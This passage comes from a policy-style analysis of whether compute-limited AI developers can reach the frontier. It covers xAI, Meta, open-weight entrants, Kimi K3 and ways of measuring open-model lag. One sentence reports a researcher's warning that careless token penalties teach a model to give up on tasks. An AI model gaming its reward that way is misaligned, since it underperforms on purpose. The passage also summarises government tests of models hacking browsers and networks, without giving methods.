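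This evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. A company with skilled engineers and tens of thousands of GPUs for research could match the previous year's best models with a final training run costing between $5 million and $20 million, and could publish the weights. That matters if a lab wants to withhold an ability that last year's models already had. The evidence does not show that the same company could build this year's best model. DeepSeek has some of the most efficient engineers in the field, but it has not yet had the best model on any independent test of overall ability described here.

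## xAI, Meta and later entrants with large clusters

DeepSeek had excellent engineers and few chips, so its record can't show how far a company could get with chips alone. xAI and Meta are better tests, because each had at least 100,000 GPUs when it tried to catch up. xAI reached the frontier within two years of its founding. Meta fell short with more chips than xAI had, rebuilt its AI division, and came close to the frontier eighteen months later. Several Western developers have since released open-weight models, most without disclosing how many chips they used.

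### xAI's rise, fall and recovery

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In 2024 the company installed 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By its own account, this took 122 days, and doubling the cluster, called Colossus, to 200,000 GPUs took another 92. xAI trained Grok 3 there and released it on 17 February 2025. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena. For a few weeks xAI, then less than two years old, arguably had the best model available to the public, though OpenAI had already shown better results from o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. By the end of March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had replaced Grok at the top of Chatbot Arena.

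Grok 3 is the best evidence that compute is enough. But xAI's cluster was five to ten times the low end of the claimed range, and one of the largest in the world at the time. If 100,000 of its H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of peak, they performed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly ninety times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek's R1 had tied for first on Chatbot Arena a month before Grok 3, so the extra compute produced a fairly small lead. xAI also started with more than chips, since Musk recruited several of his co-founders from Google and OpenAI.

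Grok later fell well behind but recovered quickly. The Intelligence Index, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines a range of tests into one score. On the version in use in August 2026, Grok 4.3 scored only 38, according to the firm's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, reached 56 with Grok 4.5 in July and 61 with Grok 4.6 in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis considered this a return to the frontier.

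Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes the improvement to a larger pretrained model and a longer round of reinforcement learning, with more problems that take many hours to solve. On the tests SpaceXAI chose to publish, Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in electrical engineering (64% against 56%) and legal work (20% against 7%). It scored lower than Fable 5.1 on a coding test (46% against 52%) and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of long command-line tasks (38% against 58%).

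Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or 4, and would be the most intelligent AI in the world on every measure. He planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by 7 December 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Meanwhile, his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software that trains and runs the models. That November, when a user asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk said no and guessed that Grok 5 would in another two or three months.

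SpaceXAI does not seem to be short of chips. It has agreements to supply about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had trouble using the Memphis site for Grok because of mismatched chips and delays in communication with its other data centres. It rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceXAI may simply have preferred the money. But it can spare more GPUs than OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, so a shortage of GPUs is probably not why it is behind.

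### Meta's two attempts

Meta had more chips than xAI from the start. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that it would own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, or the equivalent of almost 600,000 counting its other GPUs. On 5 April 2025 it released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised Maverick's second place on Chatbot Arena, but it had submitted a version tuned for conversation. The published version ranked below thirtieth. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it never released.

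Meta used very little of its computing power on the models it published. It reports that Maverick took 2.38 million H100-hours, less than the 2.79 million GPU-hours DeepSeek needed for V3. A fleet of 350,000 H100s could do that much work in seven hours. Meta also used Behemoth to train Maverick, so the total computation behind Maverick was greater, but it pretrained Behemoth on only 32,000 GPUs. Llama 4 therefore shows that a company can own several hundred thousand GPUs without producing a leading model, but it doesn't show that an enormous training run can fail.

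Zuckerberg responded mainly by hiring new people. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after it was set up. By 2 September it had released its fourth, Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 62 on the Intelligence Index. Only two models, both versions of Claude, scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use the version of Muse Spark 1.3 that achieved this score.

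Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Chen reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 had scored 63 in August, but the index had changed since then, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. On that evidence, Meta had almost caught up fifteen months after it founded the new division.

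Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, a harder set of tests that relies mostly on private questions. Opus 5.5 again scored 58. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full presumably scored 50 or less, though it led one of the nine tests. Muse Wonder, the version outside developers can buy, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta is close to the frontier, but probably at least eight points behind it rather than two.

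The new staff probably don't deserve all the credit for this, because Meta's lab also had more chips in its second attempt, about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But a lack of chips is unlikely to explain Meta's first failure, since xAI had reached the frontier with 200,000 GPUs or fewer two months before Llama 4 came out.

### Western developers of open weights

xAI and Meta both reached or approached the frontier with closed models. xAI has published the weights of some older models, such as Grok 2.5, about a year after it released them. Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on giving models away, kept Muse Wonder closed and three days later published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. The technology analyst Nick Patience observed in *Patience on AI* (2026) that Meta now has one model to sell and one to give away. Anyone who wants to show that an entrant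 can match the leading labs and then publish the result has to look at other companies.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. The company's first open-weight model, Inkling, came out a year later, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, and the company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026). The rule of thumb used above for DeepSeek's models gives

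6 × 41 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could do it in sixteen days at 40% of peak, for about $16 million in rent, less than 1% of what the company had raised. Thinking Machines said openly that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed.

Thinking Machines' next release, Inkling 2 Small, was announced on 5 November and scored 31 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 18 points more than its predecessor. That made it the best open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), but it was still 27 points below Opus 5.5. The company has not disclosed how many chips it used, although its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) names the type, Nvidia's GB300.

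Reflection AI comes closest to a direct test of the low end of the range. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded the company in March 2024. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $25 billion by 2026. It also reports that the company had agreed to buy $6.3 billion of computing from SpaceX and $1 billion from the cloud company Nebius. At $2 per chip-hour, the combined $7.3 billion would rent 100,000 H100s for about four years.

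Reflection published the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. The company ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 GB300s for four weeks (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). At the ratio used above for OpenAI's site in Abilene, that equals about 23,000 H100s, or somewhat more because the GB300 is a newer chip. The run took about 16 million H100-hours, more than a hundred times what DeepSeek reported for R1. In Reflection's own tests, Beam roughly matched GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that Z.ai had already replaced in August. Reflection designed Beam to be cheap to run, so a cluster of this size might well produce a stronger model, though the company has not shown this.

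Amazon's entry surprised people who follow open models. It closed its general AI lab in July 2026, then released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) notes that Amazon has optimised the model to run on its own chips. Amazon has not said what it trained the model on. In *Podcast #21*, the day after the release, Lambert (2026) put Ergo's score at about 38 and called it the best American open-weight model in a while.

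Nvidia designs GPUs, so it is the one entrant that can hardly run out of them. In early October, one of its Nemotron models was the sixth most used open model on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and the most used from an American company. But Nvidia has evidently either not tried to match the leading labs or not managed to. Nemotron 3 Ultra came last on almost all the tests Amazon published alongside Ergo. Nvidia announced a newer model, Nemotron 4 Super, on the same day.

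The next table gives some results from Amazon (2026) and scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Briefcase tests long office projects that require spreadsheets, memos and presentations. Its scores are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models with one another. DeepSWE tests software engineering. The Briefcase ratings come from an independent leaderboard, while Amazon ran most of the other tests itself.

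| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Intelligence Index v5 | Briefcase | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion (unknown) | about 38 | 1615 | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | 31 | 1527 | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | unknown | unknown | 1347 | 59.1% | 30.1% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion) | unknown | 1281 | 56.6% | 5.1% |
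| Reflection Beam | 501 billion (23 billion) | unknown | 976 | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | unknown | unknown | 879 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | unknown | 57 | 1570 | 71.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | unknown | 58 | 1797 | 71.3% | 65.2% |

Ergo beat both closed models on DeepSWE but scored 19 points below Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the other American open models scored very low. It also trailed Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private tests, which are probably harder to prepare for. Ergo solved 65% of the ordinary software tasks against 85% for Opus 5.5, but only 21% of the longest ones against 60%. It beat GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in CAISI's May comparison, on both sets of tasks. Ergo, Amazon's best open model, was therefore probably less than eight months behind on this kind of work, although Amazon chose the tests.

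Mistral's result does not fit a ranking of developers by chip count. Mistral owned the equivalent of a little over 30,000 H100s and may have rented more. Its model beat Muse Spark Open on all three tests in the table, though Meta's lab had about thirty times as many H100 equivalents. Meta presumably put its main effort into Muse Wonder.

### Chips and results compared

The last column below gives the distance from the best released model. For version 5 of the Intelligence Index, that model is Opus 5.5, which led when version 5 came out on 27 October. A Google model overtook Opus 5.5 the next day, so the November and December entrants were further from the frontier than the table shows.

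| Entrant and model | Chips at training time | Months from founding or restart | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 (February 2025) | 100,000 to 200,000, mostly H100s | 23 | None on Chatbot Arena |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | 32,000 for the largest model; several hundred thousand owned | 26 from the first LLaMA | Large; below 30th place on Chatbot Arena |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Unknown; company used 615,000 H100-equivalents at end of 2025 | 41 | 2 points (61 against 63) |
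| Meta, Muse Wonder Full (October 2026) | Unknown; lab used about 1 million H100-equivalents at end of 2025 | 15 | 2 points (56 against 58); probably 8 or more on version 5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Unknown | 15 | Index score unknown |
| Reflection, Beam (October 2026) | About 23,000 H100-equivalents for reinforcement learning; unknown for pretraining | 31 | Index score unknown; about level with GLM-5.2 |
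| Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | Unknown | 21 | 27 points (31 against 58) |
| Amazon, Ergo (December 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | About 20 points (38 against 58) |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Index score unknown; far behind on Amazon's tests |

Every entrant here that came within a few points of the leader had at least 100,000 GPUs, and the two that did so in 2026 had far more. This is weak evidence that a large cluster is necessary, because so many values are unknown, and DeepSeek's R1 came very near the best released reasoning models in January 2025 without one. Llama 4 is much stronger evidence that a large cluster isn't enough. The number of chips also seems to be rising. The cluster that put Grok 3 at the top in February 2025 was no larger than the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra nineteen months later, which was equivalent to about 225,000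 H100s.

An entrant with enough chips can catch up quickly. xAI took just under two years from nothing, and Meta's new division took fifteen months. These figures are a serious concern for anyone worried about how long a lab's restraint can last, but they apply to perhaps eight companies, and each would need a reason to publish what it built.

### What the successful entrants had besides chips

Staff matter a great deal, judging by what companies pay for them. Meta spent billions to replace the team behind Llama 4. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026, half a year before it released its first model. Six of xAI's twelve founders (counting Musk among the twelve) had left by February 2026, although it is unclear from the timing whether their departures contributed to Grok's decline. Hiring is hard for an entrant because the few hundred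 people who have trained a frontier model can choose where to work.

Post-training has become a second large expense. Reinforcement learning requires what developers call environments, which combine tasks for a model to attempt, a safe simulated computer to attempt them on, and a way to grade the result. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines built hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks for the model, and for many of them used another AI model to judge both how Inkling approached the problem and whether its code worked. Inkling 2 Small's score on a test of office automation rose from 5% to 46%. Size alone seems to have contributed much less, since in the first generation Inkling-Small performed about as well as the full Inkling with less than a third of the active parameters.

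However, some of that gain comes from using more compute to answer each task. Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Small writes four times as much text per task as Inkling-Small and costs almost six times as much to run. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute when answers are longer.

Reflection reports that Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during its main run, and that the company started about 1.3 billion simulated computers, including those for experiments and tests. At their peak, these occupied 883,006 virtual processors across 23 clusters. These are ordinary processors, which a count of GPUs leaves out. The method also takes judgement. To keep answers short, Reflection penalised Beam for every unnecessary token. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this carelessly, the model learns to give up, because failing takes fewer tokens than solving the problem.

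Musk hopes that private data will help Grok in a similar way. He plans to train Grok 5 on everything SpaceX has recorded in 25 years of building rockets, data that no competitor can buy. Grok 5 isn't out yet, so it is uncertain whether engineering records improve a general model much.

Experiments are harder to see from outside, but SpaceXAI's most expensive problems seem to have come from them. The company spent more than half a year replacing its training software and could not get two data centres to work together, so it was learning things that the older labs had learned earlier. More chips let a company make such mistakes faster but don't let it avoid them. This agrees with Denain and Wu's finding that final runs account for a minority of research spending.

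Whether a lab can keep going depends on its revenue. Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, according to Patience. This revenue pays for the computing it rents from SpaceXAI. Meta earns nothing directly from Muse Spark Open and little so far from Muse Wonder, but its advertising business pays for both. Thinking Machines and Reflection depend on investors. A lab with a popular model can therefore outbid an entrant for chips that are for sale, even when the entrant built the data centre.

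Lambert is surprised by how small the leading labs' advantage is. In a conversation recorded on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4, he guessed that the three leading American companies were spending ten times as much as the Chinese labs and getting only slightly better models. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, replied in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that the difference may be larger than it looks because developers train for well-known benchmarks. He added that the American coding agents were far ahead in his own use. The results on Terminal-Bench and on Amazon's longest tasks mostly support Ball.

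### Lambert's consortium

Both men expected the gap between open and closed models to grow, because the leading labs' advantages in compute, data and talent reinforce one another. Lambert's main worry was money. Companies are usually said to give away expensive models because doing so makes their other products more valuable. Cheap AI helps Nvidia sell chips and Amazon sell cloud computing, for example. Lambert doubted that this reasoning would hold if models became much more expensive, and said that nobody had ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make. The Allen Institute for AI, where he then worked, had a budget of around $100 million, and he thought the most likely way to raise that much again was to befriend a billionaire.

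Lambert has since argued that the only lasting solution is a consortium, in which many companies pay for one open model. Companies worth several hundred billion dollars, such as Netflix, could each contribute millions to a model they need but can't afford to build. He expects more companies to release small models for particular uses and fewer to release fully open models near the frontier. He cites the departures of prominent researchers from the Allen Institute and Alibaba's Qwen team as early signs of this. He also thinks that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai can't keep giving away their best work for long. Nvidia has gathered partners around Nemotron, but it is the coalition's only funder and might withdraw if its chip profits fell or its models began to compete with its biggest customers.

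Lambert accepts that a consortium would have difficulty training a model, because training takes intense concentration and committees are bad at that. Ball suggested that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could also contribute, but he doubted that a global consortium would be good for the world, and Lambert thought it would be bad for the quality of the AI. A consortium would also need the things that Meta could not immediately buy.

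The autumn of 2026 went better than Lambert had feared. Between 5 October and 1 December, Meta, Reflection, Thinking Machines and Amazon all announced strong open-weight models, each paid for by a single company or its investors. Lambert was pleasantly surprised by Ergo. These announcements are real evidence against the idea that companies would soon stop releasing open-weight models. They are weaker evidence against his more specific prediction about models near the frontier, because the best of the four scored about 20 points below Opus 5.5 and Meta did not release the weights of its strongest models.

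Licence terms are also becoming less generous. Beam has a permissive licence, but Marshall notes that a business with more than $20 million in revenue has to reach its own deal with Meta before it can offer Muse Spark Open as a paid service. Amazon asks for a share of revenue from Ergo. Lambert considers it crucial whether revenue sharing works for the developers. If it does, individual companies could go on paying for larger open models without a consortium. But these licences only bring in money if the developer can enforce them, and anyone can copy the weights.

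## Kimi K3 and the measured lag of open models

Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, is the model that best fits the claim. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Moonshot reportedly trained it on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, the low end of the claimed range. However, Moonshot says K3 is weaker overall than the best closed models. Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones range from three to ten months, largely because people measure different things.

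### How Moonshot built K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Like DeepSeek's models, it is a mixture of experts. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, so a token uses about 104 billion parameters, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). In the Kimi launch post (2026), Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, K2, meaning K2's design would have needed roughly 2.5 times as much compute to get equally good results.

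Some of that gain comes from the attention layers. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Many of K3's layers instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each new token. Moonshot also changed how layers pass on their results. In most networks, each layer adds its output to a running total and later layers receive only that total, whereas K3's layers can use selected earlier results. Moonshot divides work among the experts using a calculation based directly on the spread of the router's scores, which leaves one less setting to tune than DeepSeek's method. It published these methods and three of its software tools along with the weights, so the leading labs can use them too.

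Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that Moonshot did not publish the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the GPU-hours for K3. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Several people told Bloomberg that these were H200s, which are as fast as H100s at calculation but have more memory. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal. Three people told The Information that Moonshot also trained K3 on Blackwells, Nvidia's newer generation, which American rules are meant to keep from Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot had to link eight-chip Blackwell servers across several data centres. The total may therefore have been well above 20,000 H100-equivalents. A White House official has also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, which would have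 reduced the compute it needed.

The rule of thumb used above for DeepSeek gives a rough idea of the final run. If Moonshot pretrained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, the run took

6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If Kimi K3 was trained on 45 trillion tokens, the number Thinking Machines used for Inkling, its training compute would be 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% of peak, 20,000 H200s could do the training in 30 to 41 days. At 20%, which is more typical of Chinese developers, it would take twice as long. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost between $30 million and $80 million, and reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs would add to this. The estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra is 25 to 34 times as large as Kimi K3's.

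Epoch AI's figures for an earlier Moonshot model suggest that compute and ability are only loosely connected. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's scale of general ability and Grok 4 scored 147, so Moonshot matched Grok 4 six and a half months later with about 1% of the compute. xAI seems to have used its compute poorly, though, because GPT-5 scored 150 with roughly an eighth as much compute as Grok 4. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

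Few people can run K3, although anyone can download it. At four bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 GPUs or similar chips. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because it lacked computing power, Yicai reported at the time. The company was soon discussing a much larger successor, K4, but did not have the advanced chips to train it, according to The Information.

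### Outside tests of K3 and GLM

K3's main open-weight rival was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 scored 57.1 a month later, about three points below the 60 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored in June. K3 was also the first open model to take first place on WebDev Arena, where people vote on websites built by the models.

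K3 did much worse at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together before the weights came out, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 achieved it for none. Arbitrary code execution means the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine.

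UK AISI and CAISI also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The network had no defenders, and the institutes call their results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on K3, which Moonshot hosted. The difference on code execution is still too large to attribute easily to the testing conditions.

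*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, is more favorable. K3 recovered from failed approaches and kept track of long attacks more reliably than GLM-5.2. It also solved some tasks from a suite on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved tasks from that suite in early 2026. Irregular concludes that the gap between open and closed models may be shrinking on some long attacks.

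In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, with six as his best guess. He thought Moonshot was closer to them in post-training than in pretraining. He also warned that all the published scores came from K3's maximum effort setting, at which it typically generates far more text than its rivals on similar tests.

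Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

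### Turning scores into months

The simplest way to measure lag is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. As yaroslavvb notes, this is the lag at GLM-5.2's own level. It does not measure how long an open model will take to reach the 60 that Fable 5 had already scored.

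A single index also depends on which tests its makers put in it and how they weight them. CAISI and Epoch AI instead estimate each model's ability statistically from results on many tests. On CAISI's scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A computer finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Two models' scores can then be compared even if the models did not take all the same tests, because success on a hard test counts for more. The Epoch Capabilities Index works similarly, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150.

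According to Epoch AI, the best open models were on average three months and 7 points behind on this index in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months and 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The margins of error are wide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159, which extends from below GPT-5 to above GPT-5.5. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, but the rise from three months to four is too small to be strong evidence that the gap is growing. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI calls it a slight widening.

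The team that runs WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, used a more direct method in *How far behind are open models* (2026). It set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI released its o1 preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so each of those counts as a gap of 4.3 months. The team collected about 110 such gaps. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

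The obvious explanation for the difference is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not, and the WeirdML team suspects that the lag on real work is longer still. Part of the difference could also come from how the models were tested. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, which may have made closed models seem to reach a given score earlier than they really did.

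All these methods measure how long open models took to close past gaps, and leave out the gaps that are still open. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, has this limitation. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February on 70 short hacking tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on a simulated network. UK AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In April, however, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances the institute had ever measured. Estimating how long a lab's restraint will last requires predicting whether open models will repeat those advances, and UK AISI warned that its result does not do this.

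### Benchmarks from successive periods

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argue against measuring every model with the same tests. People design a benchmark to separate the models of the day, developers work on it until most models do well, and interest in it then fades. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divide the history of language models into three periods (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and give each its own tests. The tests for the early scaling period were school mathematics, short programming exercises, trivia and exam questions. Meta's Llama 2 was the first open model to come near the frontier in that period.

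According to Cloutier and colleagues, each period begins when a leading lab moves ahead with a new method. The other labs then work out what it did and catch up. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves and found that open models matched the closed model that started each period in half the time this had taken in the period before.

The SemiAnalysis figure and the WeirdML team's finding that the lag is growing can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The SemiAnalysis figure measures how fast a new method spreads, while the first closed model of a period may no longer be the leader by the time others match it. The timing also matters, because SemiAnalysis published in August, after two months of strong open releases, including K3 and GLM-5.3, and the WeirdML team published before any of them came out. If the gap moves in cycles, as Cloutier and colleagues believe, a trend fitted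 to a few months of data could easily point the wrong way.

### What a month is worth

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on tasks that are mostly software work, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. A lag in months therefore translates into a ratio:

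ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

| Lag | Ratio | Task length of the follower when the leader manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 2.7 hours |

At this pace, a four-month lead means the leader can handle tasks more than twice as long as its followers can. If the lag in months stays the same while progress speeds up, the followers fall further behind in ability.

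Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, fitted curves to METR's earlier data for *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026). It estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months and that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Those figures imply that the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. At METR's newer rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2.3. Mozilla also found that the open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, which would have brought them level with the closed models in about eleven months. That no longer looks likely, because the leading models are now improving faster than that.

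The evidence on open models' task lengths is thin. A commenter on the WeirdML team's article says that METR last tested a Chinese model, a Kimi K2 model, in November 2025. It managed tasks of 58 minutes, about the same length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed, which was then more than eight months old. That lag is nearly twice the one Mozilla calculated.

### How a saturated test hides a gap

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so their scores are close even if their abilities differ. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving any task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks on a test, the stronger solves 91%, a gap of 41 points. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 95%, the stronger solves 99.5%, a gap of less than five points. The gap is also small on a test that is far too hard, because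 both models score close to zero.

Moonshot's own results for K3 include a clear example of this. GPQA Diamond is the set of science questions on which DeepSeek's V3 scored 59% in 2024. SWE Marathon and FrontierSWE both consist of long software projects. GDPval-AA tests professional work and uses Elo ratings. All other scores are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) |
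|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 91.2 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 46.2 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| GDPval-AA | 1668 | 1514 | 1748 | 1760 |

GLM-5.2 was three points behind GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly level with Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It was 27 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE and 26 points behind on SWE Marathon. Comparing the models only on the science questions would make them seem about equally good.

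An index made of many tests can have the same problem. According to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the leader on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September, and open models held fifth through eighth place. On the harder version 5, Amazon's Ergo was about 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. A Chinese model may well score higher than Ergo, so the gap for the best open model could be smaller.

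The change of version alone widened the gap between Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Opus 5.5 from two points to probably eight or more. If the best open model's gap grew in the same proportion, it would have gone from three points to at least twelve. Open models therefore didn't necessarily lose 17 points in the autumn.

### The estimates side by side

| Date | Source | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
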